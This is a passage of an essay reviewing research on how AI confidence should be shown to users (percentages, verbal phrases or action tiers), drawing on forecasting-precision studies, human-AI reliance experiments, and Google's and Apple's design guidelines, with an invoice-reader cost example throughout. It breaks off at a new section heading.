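Even a single user with perfectly placed tiers can need the number to combine with other evidence. Suppose two items are in the "check" tier, one at 0.95 and the other at 0.50. The clerk sees that the amount on each matches its purchase order, which the system hasn't used. If a match is five times as likely when the reading is right as when it is wrong, it multiplies the odds that each reading is right by five. This raises the confidence from 0.95 to about 0.99 for one item and from 0.50 to 0.83 for the other. The clerk should now use the first item without checking it, at an average cost of 2.08 instead of 4.21 for a check, but still check the second. If both items were labeled only "check", the clerk couldn't tell which one to use.

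Combining several outputs causes a similar problem. An invoice with ten fields, all in the "use" tier, has about an 82% chance of being entirely correct if each field has a 98% chance, and about a 99% chance if each has a 99.9% chance, assuming independent errors. But a manager who wants to know how many errors to expect among 1,000 items doesn't need each item's probability, only the tier's average accuracy. At 95.5%, the expected number is 45, even if some items are more likely to be correct than others.

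Costs can also change after the system has assigned the tiers. Say a firm with an error cost of 60 stores 10,000 readings, half at 0.99 confidence and half at 0.92, all marked "use". It later needs them for a tax audit, where an error costs 200. If it kept only the labels, its cheapest option is to check every reading, for 49,000 including rework. With the numbers, it can use the 0.99 readings unchecked and check only the 0.92 ones, for 38,000. A system that shows only tiers should still log the confidence behind them, since storing a number costs almost nothing.

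Finally, clerks who can't get through every "check" item need to know which to check first, and the tier doesn't rank the items within it. The service could sort the list by confidence without showing the percentages.

### A test on 888,328 forecasts

The main evidence on how much detail real probability estimates contain comes from foreign policy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data set has 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed.

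The researchers scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. They then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They scored the rounded forecasts the same way and calculated the percentage increase in the score for each question.

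The bins are based on the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Phrases like "we assess" suggest only that a claim is probably true, so they correspond to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence correspond to three. Official lists of terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" correspond to seven, which are equally wide in one version and narrower at the ends in the version the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. The table gives the mean for each group, with the median in brackets.

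| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven bins, 2015 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.153 (0.121) | +31.4% (22.1%) | +11.8% (7.3%) | +1.9% (1.2%) | +0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 (0.162) | +15.0% (9.9%) | +5.9% (3.6%) | +0.5% (0.2%) | +0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 (0.100) | +48.6% (30.1%) | +17.8% (11.0%) | +3.3% (2.4%) | +0.8% (0.9%) |
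| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | +562.0% (141.7%) | +236.1% (54.7%) | +40.4% (10.2%) | +6.1% (1.7%) |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, lose by far the most accuracy on a coarse scale. Their percentage losses look so large partly because their original errors were tiny, but the medians also show a clear pattern of larger losses for better forecasters. Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy with seven bins.

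The last two columns are the most useful for a designer. Both schemes have seven bins, but narrowing the end bins cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. So where the cut-offs fall can matter as much as how many there are. For example, an invoice reader that is usually more than 90% confident would put nearly everything in the top tier of an equal-width scale.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which the median loss was no longer statistically significant. The average across questions was 6.1, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster could support 11.3 bins. In the paper's simplest regression, a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster could support about 3.6.

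One hour of training in probabilistic reasoning raised the number of bins people's forecasts could support by about two-thirds of a bin, even after allowing for accuracy. Education and numeracy made no clear difference, and people who often avoided multiples of 10% couldn't support more bins than people who rarely did. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports from earlier research that superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points, but that finer steps do not in themselves imply better scores.

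### Problems with rounding as a test

Rounding to a midpoint merges forecasts that differ, and it may also give the merged group the wrong probability. Suppose a forecaster's forecasts above 50% are all exactly 98%, and 98% of them are right. Merging these forecasts loses nothing, since they are identical, but rounding them to 75% raises the expected Brier score from 0.0196 to 0.0725. Reporting each tier's measured accuracy would avoid this error. Friedman and colleagues say their findings held when they rounded to the average forecast in each bin instead, although the figures above all use midpoints.

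Rounding can also improve a score by making overly extreme forecasts more moderate. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts to seven equal bins, the median error on the most extreme ones fell by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Superforecasters' extreme forecasts got much worse. For the other forecasters, the test measures the value of detail and the harm of overconfidence together, so measuring only the value of detail would require recalibrating the forecasts first.

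*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that mistakes in recording outcomes can similarly make capped probabilities score better than the true ones under the logarithmic rule. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events with a true probability of 99.9% will appear to happen about 97.9% of the time, and a forecaster who rounds down to 98% will score better than one who correctly says 99.9%.

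The number of bins a forecaster can support also depends on the amount of data, because small losses become statistically significant only in large samples. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why people who answered more questions could support more bins. They also note that the project didn't randomly assign people to use words or numbers, so the study measures the effect of rounding numerical forecasts and can't show how people would judge if they had only words.

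I think the most serious limitation for tier design is the Brier score itself.

Richardson explains that the Brier score weighs errors as if users had every possible ratio of C to L in equal numbers, but the real ratios he collects range from about 0.01 to 0.125, for jobs such as drying raisins, fuelling aircraft and gritting roads. Pooling the invoice items at 0.99 and 0.92 raises the expected Brier score by 2.9%. It raises costs by 29% for the firm with an error cost of 200 and doesn't change them for the firm with an error cost of 60. Friedman and colleagues accept that better accuracy won't always improve decisions, but argue for keeping the detail because nobody can know in advance where it will matter. That argument is good for an intelligence report with many readers, but much weaker for a clerk with three possible actions and known costs. Friedman and colleagues also didn't place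 any of their bins to suit a particular decision.

### Whether the result carries over to AI forecasters

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the human forecasters who lost the most accuracy from rounding. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and was down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark.

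No published study appears to have repeated the rounding test on AI forecasts, so it's unclear whether precision goes with skill in AI systems as it does in people. If it does, three tiers would discard much of the information in these systems' forecasts. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal precision, because a forecaster can score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones without being able to tell an 80% chance from a 90% chance. The near-tie was also between teams, and combining forecasts averages out some of the noise in each. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

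The closest evidence, on calibration and noise, comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast news events under five scoring rules that all reward honest probabilities. They tested each version on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 11.0 percentage points before training and between 4.3 and 9.5 points afterwards. A gap of that size could obscure the difference between 0.92 and 0.99, although recalibration might remove much of the gap.

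The versions also differed in noise, which is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome. Training on the logarithmic score produced the least noise. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a less noisy forecaster may be preferable when people act directly on single forecasts. It could therefore make sense to use different numbers of tiers for two models with nearly the same Brier score. The main comparison used one training run per scoring rule on a single model, which isn't enough to establish which rule is best for this purpose.

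Forecasting elections is also a different task from reading invoices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success decays on less traditional questions, and confidence in a document reading is even further from the traditional ones. However, the designer of an invoice reader can measure what using tiers would cost. After calibrating both the numbers and the proposed tiers on separate data, the designer can use a few thousand checked items to calculate what each customer would have paid with each, and take the difference in euros.

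### Reasons to stay coarse

Blackwell's theorem assumes ideal users, but real users may misread a percentage, ignore it or have no time to compare it with a cut-off. For these users, a tier that they follow can be more useful than a number.

The last digits of a probability may also be noise, and it takes a lot of data to show otherwise. A tester needs about 5,300 checked items in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming, at the usual 5% significance level, that items scored 0.97 are more reliable than items scored 0.96. Telling 0.99 from 0.92 takes about 130 in each group. A firm with a few hundred checked invoices can therefore justify separating "high" from "medium", but not 97% from 96%.

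This argument supports using fewer digits, but not action-linked tiers in particular, since "about 95%" would also satisfy it. Tiers don't remove the noise either, so an item whose confidence varies between 0.97 and 0.985 will switch between "check" and "use". These switches do little harm so close to the cut-off, but they can confuse a clerk who sees the same invoice twice.

A different argument for coarse messages comes from economics. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a sender who knows something a receiver needs but wants the receiver to act a little differently than the receiver would choose to. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't verify it. Exact reports then fail because the sender would skew every number. The receiver, expecting this, would stop taking the numbers at face value, so only messages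 that cover whole ranges can be credible.

In their standard example, the unknown quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose it is the confidence in an AI output, and the user wants to rely on the output to exactly that degree, while the vendor wants reliance to be 0.1 higher. Two messages can work, "low" for confidence below 0.3 and "high" for confidence above it. A user who hears "low" relies on the output at 0.15, the middle of that range, and a user who hears "high" relies on it at 0.65. When the true confidence is 0.3, the vendor would like reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The vendor therefore prefers to say "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and has no reason to lie.

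The maximum number of credible tiers is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the difference between what the two sides want. That allows seven tiers at b = 0.01, three at 0.05 and two at 0.1. From 0.25 upwards, no message is credible. The tiers also get wider towards the top when the sender wants more reliance. At b = 0.05 the cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47, so 0.92 and 0.99 would share a tier, although the invoice firm most needs to tell them apart.

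AI developers have interests of their own. A vendor that charges per item may want customers to accept more outputs, and one that fears lawsuits may want them to check more. But the model fits an invoice reader poorly, because customers can verify the reports. A firm that checks a sample will soon learn whether items marked 99% are right 99% of the time, and it can put a penalty for overstatement in the contract. The model fits better where users rarely learn the outcome, as with a tenant's one-off legal question or a forecast for 2050, so an exact percentage from an interested party deserves some suspicion there.

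Even in those cases, detail is lost only because of mistrust. Both sides in the example would do better on average if the sender could prove the exact number, so independent audits are a better remedy than fewer tiers. A vendor who chooses the cut-offs can also set them to serve its own interests. Suppose half the items have a 0.99 probability of being correct, the other half have 0.85, and each error costs the customer 60. If the vendor puts them all in one tier and truthfully reports that it is 92% accurate, the customer will use everything, at an average cost of 4.80 an item. A customer who could see the probabilities would check the weaker half and pay 3.80. A customer who can't see them should at least insist on setting the cut-offs.

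## How people act on percentages, words and labels

The case for tiers depends partly on the assumption that users misread or ignore percentages. To test this, researchers have to show people the same confidence level in different formats and compare their decisions.

Few studies have measured what people do. Many instead ask people how much they trust or like a system. Those ratings are easier to collect, but they can move in the opposite direction from behavior. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with help from an AI system. Those who saw how uncertain the predictions were relied on them less than those who didn't, but were modestly more satisfied with the system.

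In studies that measured decisions, people mostly made better ones with numbers than with words or colours. But the participants were pricing lottery tickets or sheltering from simulated tornadoes. No published experiment appears to have compared how people act on the same language model answers when these are labelled with percentages and when they are labelled with tiers.

### Words against numbers

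In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success for a planned invasion of Cuba at about 30%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether such phrases change what people do. They recruited 200 people in the UK online and gave each five lottery tickets, one at a time, that could win 200 pence. 51 randomly chosen participants saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other 149 saw it as a phrase. Each participant then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price, so participants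 did best by naming their true lowest price.

| Chance of winning | Phrase | What the ticket was worth on average (pence) | Average price with the number | Average price with the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50 | 97.8 | 89.3 |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100 | 120.5 | 109.0 |
| 75% | Likely | 150 | 153.8 | 140.3 |
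| 99% | Virtually certain | 198 | 173.4 | 163.2 |

When the chance was 50% or higher, people who saw a phrase asked for 10 to 13 pence less for the ticket than people who saw the number, but these differences were significant only at the lenient 10% level. The phrases brought the price closer to the ticket's worth at 25% and 50%, and moved it further away only at 75% and 99%. At 1%, both groups wanted about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence, so seeing a number doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

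People might have asked for less because they misread the phrase. On average they took "likely" to mean 69.5%, with individual answers from 25% to 100%. A 69.5% chance of 200 pence is worth 139 pence, and they asked for 140, so misreading alone could explain the price. To rule this out, Bodenberger and Thommes repeated the comparison using only people who had read each phrase roughly as intended, matched by age and gender with people who saw numbers. The difference was then 14 pence at 50% and 23 pence at 75%. Bodenberger and Thommes conclude that people dislike not knowing the exact chance, even when they guess it correctly.

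This may well be right, but the matched comparison is less reliable than the original one. It keeps only 61 of the 149 people for "likely", and people who read a phrase as intended may differ from the rest in ways that age and gender don't capture.

The phrases come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC gives each phrase a numerical range, such as 66% to 100% for "likely". According to Bodenberger and Thommes, David Budescu and colleagues showed in 2012 and 2014 that readers systematically misinterpret these phrases, and that printing the range next to the phrase brings readers closer to the intended meaning. A designer can easily do the same with tiers by writing "High (90% or more)" instead of "High". This will help only partly if people also dislike vagueness itself, because a range is still vague.

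Words can also influence whether people accept an answer. Research by Teigen and Brun, which Bodenberger and Thommes discuss, suggests that "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that something won't happen, while even a low percentage tends to sound positive. "Low confidence" may therefore make people more reluctant to use an answer than "30% likely to be correct" does. That could lead a firm to discard an invoice item at 30% when it should check it.

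People who give forecasts tend to prefer words, while people who receive them tend to prefer numbers. Forecasters prefer words partly because a vague phrase lets them keep some credibility after a mistake. A company whose chatbot hedges in conversational language by default is in the forecaster's position, so its preference is weak evidence about what helps users.

### Whether numbers look too scientific

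Intelligence agencies have resisted using percentages because they fear that decision-makers will mistake a personal judgement for a measurement. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood in its products.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigour, making people more ready to support proposed actions and less likely to feel they need more information. They ran survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who saw numbers were instead less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information first.

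Less support for risky actions isn't necessarily better judgement, because a risky action is sometimes the right one. But the result weakens the argument that numbers make people reckless.

It also contrasts with the lottery experiment, where people who saw numbers valued a risky ticket more highly. Perhaps a phrase makes a lottery ticket's odds less clear, while a number makes the risk in a policy proposal harder to overlook. A chatbot's answer is more like the proposal than the ticket, because it is usually worded confidently. If so, a percentage would make users more cautious, but this is a guess from two very different tasks.

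### Colours and official warnings

The most detailed comparison of categories with numbers comes from tornado research. The US National Weather Service issues a "watch" when tornadoes are possible and a "warning" when one is imminent or under way, and it advises people to take shelter during a warning. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) compared this system with colour codes and with percentages, given as either single figures or ranges such as 10–20%.

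The participants were 489 students at the University of Washington, who played a game with 40 storms and seven forecast updates per storm. They started with 24,000 points. At each update they could wait, take shelter for a little over 300 points, or decide not to take shelter. An unsheltered player hit by a tornado lost 1,500 points. Leaving aside the option of waiting, shelter was worth buying under the cost-loss rule when the chance of a tornado was above 303/1,500, or about 20%.

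Students who saw percentages understood the likelihood best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Students who saw colours trusted the forecasts least and overestimated the likelihood most. They were also the most likely to confuse likelihood with severity, even though everyone had been told in the instructions that all the storms would have similar winds.

Percentages did best in this experiment even though players had to replace an old forecast with a new one up to seven times per storm. This counts against one argument for tiers, that numbers are too demanding when information changes quickly. However, Gulacsik and colleagues also cite a wildfire study in which colours led to better decisions than text under time pressure, but worse ones without it. So a colour may still work better than a percentage when people are hurried enough.

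The comparison with watches and warnings tests more than format, because two categories carry less information than a percentage. The line between "watch" and "warning" wasn't set at 20%, the threshold that mattered in the game. A tier that began at exactly 20% might have worked as well as the percentage. This explanation fits the colours less well, because students also misunderstood what the colours measured.

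Two other tornado experiments compared a plain warning area, which shows only where the danger is, with five formats that also showed how likely it was, two using colour and three using numbers alone. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people understood more when the likelihood was included. This supports telling people how likely a tornado is, but a comparison with a plain warning can't show whether they need a number.

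Giving a probability may also help preserve trust after an unnecessary warning. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's finding that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that gave a probability. According to Gulacsik and colleagues, adding the probability preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did. An invoice clerk who sees "95% likely to be correct" beside "check" may likewise keep trusting the system when most checks find no errors.

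There is less evidence that people act differently on neighbouring colours, such as the Met Office's yellow and amber. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, 2023) discusses an earlier survey about a 2017 windstorm, in which people in amber areas perceived more risk than those in yellow areas but didn't report behaving differently. Mistakes by some participants may have hidden a real difference, and the survey measured reported rather than observed behaviour.

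### Labels and percentages on chatbot answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on language model answers. Its 5,151 participants, all US adults who used AI at least once a month, each saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange. The question was about a physics calculation, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer could be right or wrong. Some people saw a label of high or low confidence under the answer, and others saw 85% or 30%. The remaining groups saw the label in a more prominent bubble, icons for sources, sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra.

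People trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels than with percentages (by 0.13 standard deviations), but neither format differed significantly from showing no confidence level. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the format made no significant difference to their trust.

This is weak evidence for labels. The participants rated trust and accuracy on five-point scales and never had to act on an answer. A format also doesn't help people if it raises their trust in right and wrong answers alike. It has to help them tell the two apart, and no format had a clear advantage at that.

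People also reacted very little to the confidence itself. Across the formats that showed it, they gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Someone who took 30% at face value would conclude that the answer was probably wrong, yet the average rating for low confidence was above the middle of the scale. The pattern did not differ significantly between labels and percentages. (People may pay more attention to a question of their own than to a screenshot of somebody else's.)

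The numbers may have had so little effect because people interpret them differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

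An exact percentage can still leave people unsure what it refers to. "Confidence: 87%" fits all of these readings, while "87% likely to be correct" rules out several. Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels, especially for serious questions, although people in the experiment trusted percentages slightly less. The preferences people state in interviews are no better a guide to their decisions than the trust they report.

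Other AI research suggests that format can matter, but it doesn't settle which format is best. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) studied medical image diagnosis and found that the way a model's uncertainty is presented can significantly influence people's reliance on the model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which displays with ordered levels were more effective at guiding how people used a model, which gives some support to tiers.

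The preference for numbers over categories rests mainly on evidence from tornado forecasts, and the preference for numbers over words rests mainly on evidence from lottery tickets and national security scenarios. Like a tornado forecast, an AI answer gives someone a probability and a choice about what to do. But people know what a tornado is, while many are unsure what an AI's confidence refers to.

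A firm with enough invoices could run the missing experiment itself by randomly giving half its clerks percentages and the other half tiers with printed cut-offs, then counting how many wrong items each group checks. It would need about 200 wrong items per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of wrong items checked, and more if some clerks are much more careful than others. If 4.5% of items are wrong, that means about 4,400 items per format. The firm would also need to count unnecessary checks, because clerks who check everything will catch every error they can recognize.

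### When the stated confidence is wrong

No format can make up for confidence that is badly wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

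| Average stated confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice (percentage points) | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 | Not applicable |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 | 26% |

Shifting the AI's confidence by ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit people got from its advice. Overconfidence led them to adopt more wrong suggestions, and underconfidence led them to reject more right ones. The three groups behaved very differently but did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, which is a good reason to give little weight to studies that measure only stated trust.

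In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters now recognized that its confidence was off. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI, but they also trusted it less and rejected more of its correct suggestions, even though it was as accurate as before. Overall, the warnings and feedback didn't significantly improve their results. Correcting the numbers before anyone sees them is therefore better than warning users that they are off.

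Fregosi and colleagues ran a similar test with labels, giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points with "miscalibrated" confidence.

The paper applies "calibrated" to single answers, meaning high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" means the reverse. In the terms of the lease example, calibrated labels have perfect discrimination and miscalibrated labels are exactly backwards. People therefore gained 20 points when the label was always a correct guide and only 2 when it was always misleading. Any real system will fall somewhere in between.

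In a single session, each participant saw eight puzzles where the label was a good guide and seven where it was backwards. The labels were therefore almost worthless overall, but people followed them anyway. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in a 2022 paper, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's accuracy, because of how people misinterpret probabilities. If users treat 85% and 30% as nearly the same, moving the displayed numbers further apart might improve their decisions. But the exaggerated numbers will mislead anyone who learns to read them correctly, and the firm can no longer test the displayed figures against its records.

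### Hedges in the right place

A few words can have a large effect if they appear next to the right outputs. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. They asked 210 people to take the role of the person giving instructions, who in most versions couldn't see the board, and judge recorded moves. When the AI gave its usual messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones.

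In another version, the AI's message described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge whenever the move was wrong. Participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones. Part of the improvement came from the description, which let people notice for themselves that the AI had picked the wrong piece.

The researchers placed these hedges with the answers in hand, which no working system can do. They also tried placing them according to the model's own uncertainty. That signal separated wrong moves from right ones only slightly better than chance, scoring about 55% on the measure where guessing scores 50%. People still deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. (The participants said how they would respond, and their choices did not affect a live game.)

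The exact wording seems to matter as well. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers when those answers began "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty had a smaller effect. OpenAI's sample phrases, such as "I think" and "It might be", could therefore affect people differently even when the model uses them to express the same degree of doubt.

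### Scores for whole answers, steps and words

A chatbot's answer may contain several claims, some much more likely to be right than others, so a single score can hide an unreliable one. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared answer from the language model GPT-4o-mini, and made sure half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

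None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy, which was 66% with no uncertainty shown, 62% with a score for the whole answer, and 65% with scores for reasoning steps or words. Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%.

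Designers can't assume that more information will make people more careful. Participants who saw a neat diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score on every step may have felt that someone had already checked it. One said they hadn't verified an answer because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information.

The experiment didn't show tiers to any group, and it is weaker evidence about percentages in general. The whole-answer scores came straight from the model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with good scores, because models in real use are often overconfident too. Better scores might have helped. The three displays also differed in design (a bar, a diagram and a heat map), so the effects may come from the design as much as the level of detail.

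### Whether "medium" makes people check

The middle tier is usually the one where users should check the output, so it matters whether they take middling confidence as a reason to check it or to ignore it.

Researchers have often avoided the question of how people act on middling confidence. In *Why not both?* (2025), a University of Edinburgh experiment, people recruited online guessed whether someone earned more than 100,000 dollars. The paper counts model predictions below 65% as low confidence and those above 80% as high, and leaves out those in between because it is unclear how to class them. Showing the model's probability was enough to improve accuracy. The gains came mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident, so a designer can learn little from them about an answer at 70%.

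The puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues included a medium label. The table gives ratios for two kinds of mistake. A ratio above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

| AI's stated confidence | Keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right | Giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.48 |
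| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 | 2.24 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 | 1.87 |

When the AI's answer was labeled medium confidence, people very rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own more often than they switched. They seem to have taken "medium" mostly as a reason to trust their own answer, which is closer to ignoring the advice than to checking it, although they could check only by thinking again and had nothing to look up. Only five puzzles had a medium label, so the ratios may reflect how hard those five were.

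*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes a different use of the same three words. Participants saw a forecast that gave the risk in numbers and the forecaster's confidence as low, medium or high, then decided whether to turn something off. Low confidence generally led to more turn-offs than high confidence when the forecast risk was 25%, and to fewer when it was 50% or 75%. This is reasonable if people took low confidence to mean that the true risk might be less extreme than the forecast. Medium confidence had no consistent effect compared with either low or high.

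Some evidence suggests that doubt makes people check answers further. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that confidence would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". In their separate survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time. They mostly looked things up online or read the sources, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

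People's behavior in the medical experiment is less encouraging. Among participants who saw a score for the whole answer, 53% reported using the internet when the AI was wrong and 38% when it was right. The score may not be why they checked more when the AI was wrong, because people who saw no score showed a similar, though not statistically significant, pattern (57% and 48%). They may have noticed that some answers looked odd.

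None of this suggests that labeling an output "medium" reliably makes people check it, so a designer who wants users to check will probably have to ask them to.

### Numeracy and expertise

Designers often defend labels by saying that many people struggle with percentages. Bodenberger and Thommes gave their participants a short numeracy test and found that numeracy mattered most for small chances. For the ticket with a 1% chance, people who scored in the top half asked for roughly 40 to 60 pence less than people in the lowest quarter, which was closer to the ticket's real value of 2 pence. At 50% and above, numeracy made no significant difference.

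This shows that less numerate people made worse decisions about unlikely wins, but it doesn't show that words would help them, because the analysis combined people who saw numbers with people who saw phrases. To justify labels, a researcher would have to show that less numerate people decide better with labels than with numbers. The tornado experiment can't show this, because all its participants were university students, with an average age of 19.

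Confidence scores can mislead experts too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 professionals in breast cancer care, mostly radiologists, to classify ultrasound images with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which reduced their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them agree with the AI less and take longer to reach a diagnosis. The extra time suggests that clinicians, at least, look more closely when the AI's confidence is low. However, the group was small, and everyone went through the stages of the experiment in the same order.

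In the national security experiments, neither professionals nor the public showed any sign of an illusion of rigour. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Numbers may therefore suit the people who read confidence ratings but not the people who assign them, which matters if a firm asks its own staff to rate AI outputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that training may correct the bias.

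An AI's confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The AI's certainty explained about 12% of the variation that other factors didn't account for. A clerk who accepts a wrong reading marked "99%" may therefore feel surer of it and have less reason to recheck the invoice.

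## Telling the user what to do at each tier

If the word "medium" doesn't reliably make people check an output, a designer can put the instruction on the label instead. Google and Apple both recommend this. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google's People + AI Guidebook, advises teams that sort confidence into categories to state what a user should do under each one. Google also asks what a user should do when a system is 85.8% certain rather than 87%, and suggests leaving the confidence out if it makes no difference to the user's decision.

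In its design guidelines, Apple similarly advises developers to turn confidence into a suggestion whenever possible. For example, a feature that predicts prices would display "This is a good time to buy" or "Consider waiting for a better price" instead of a percentage. Where an app must show confidence directly, Apple suggests categories such as "high chance" and "low chance". It reserves numbers for settings where people expect them, such as weather forecasts and polls. Apple also advises against showing any confidence until the developer has verified that it corresponds to the quality of the results.

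Neither company publishes a controlled test of this advice. Google bases its guidebook partly on dozens of its own user studies but keeps the details private, and Apple cites no studies. Google doesn't follow the advice in its own sample screen, which sorts running routes into "best match", "good match" and "match unsure" without naming an action. Leaving out the action hardly matters when the user is choosing a running route, but it would matter if the user were handling an invoice.

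### Adding an instruction to an existing tier

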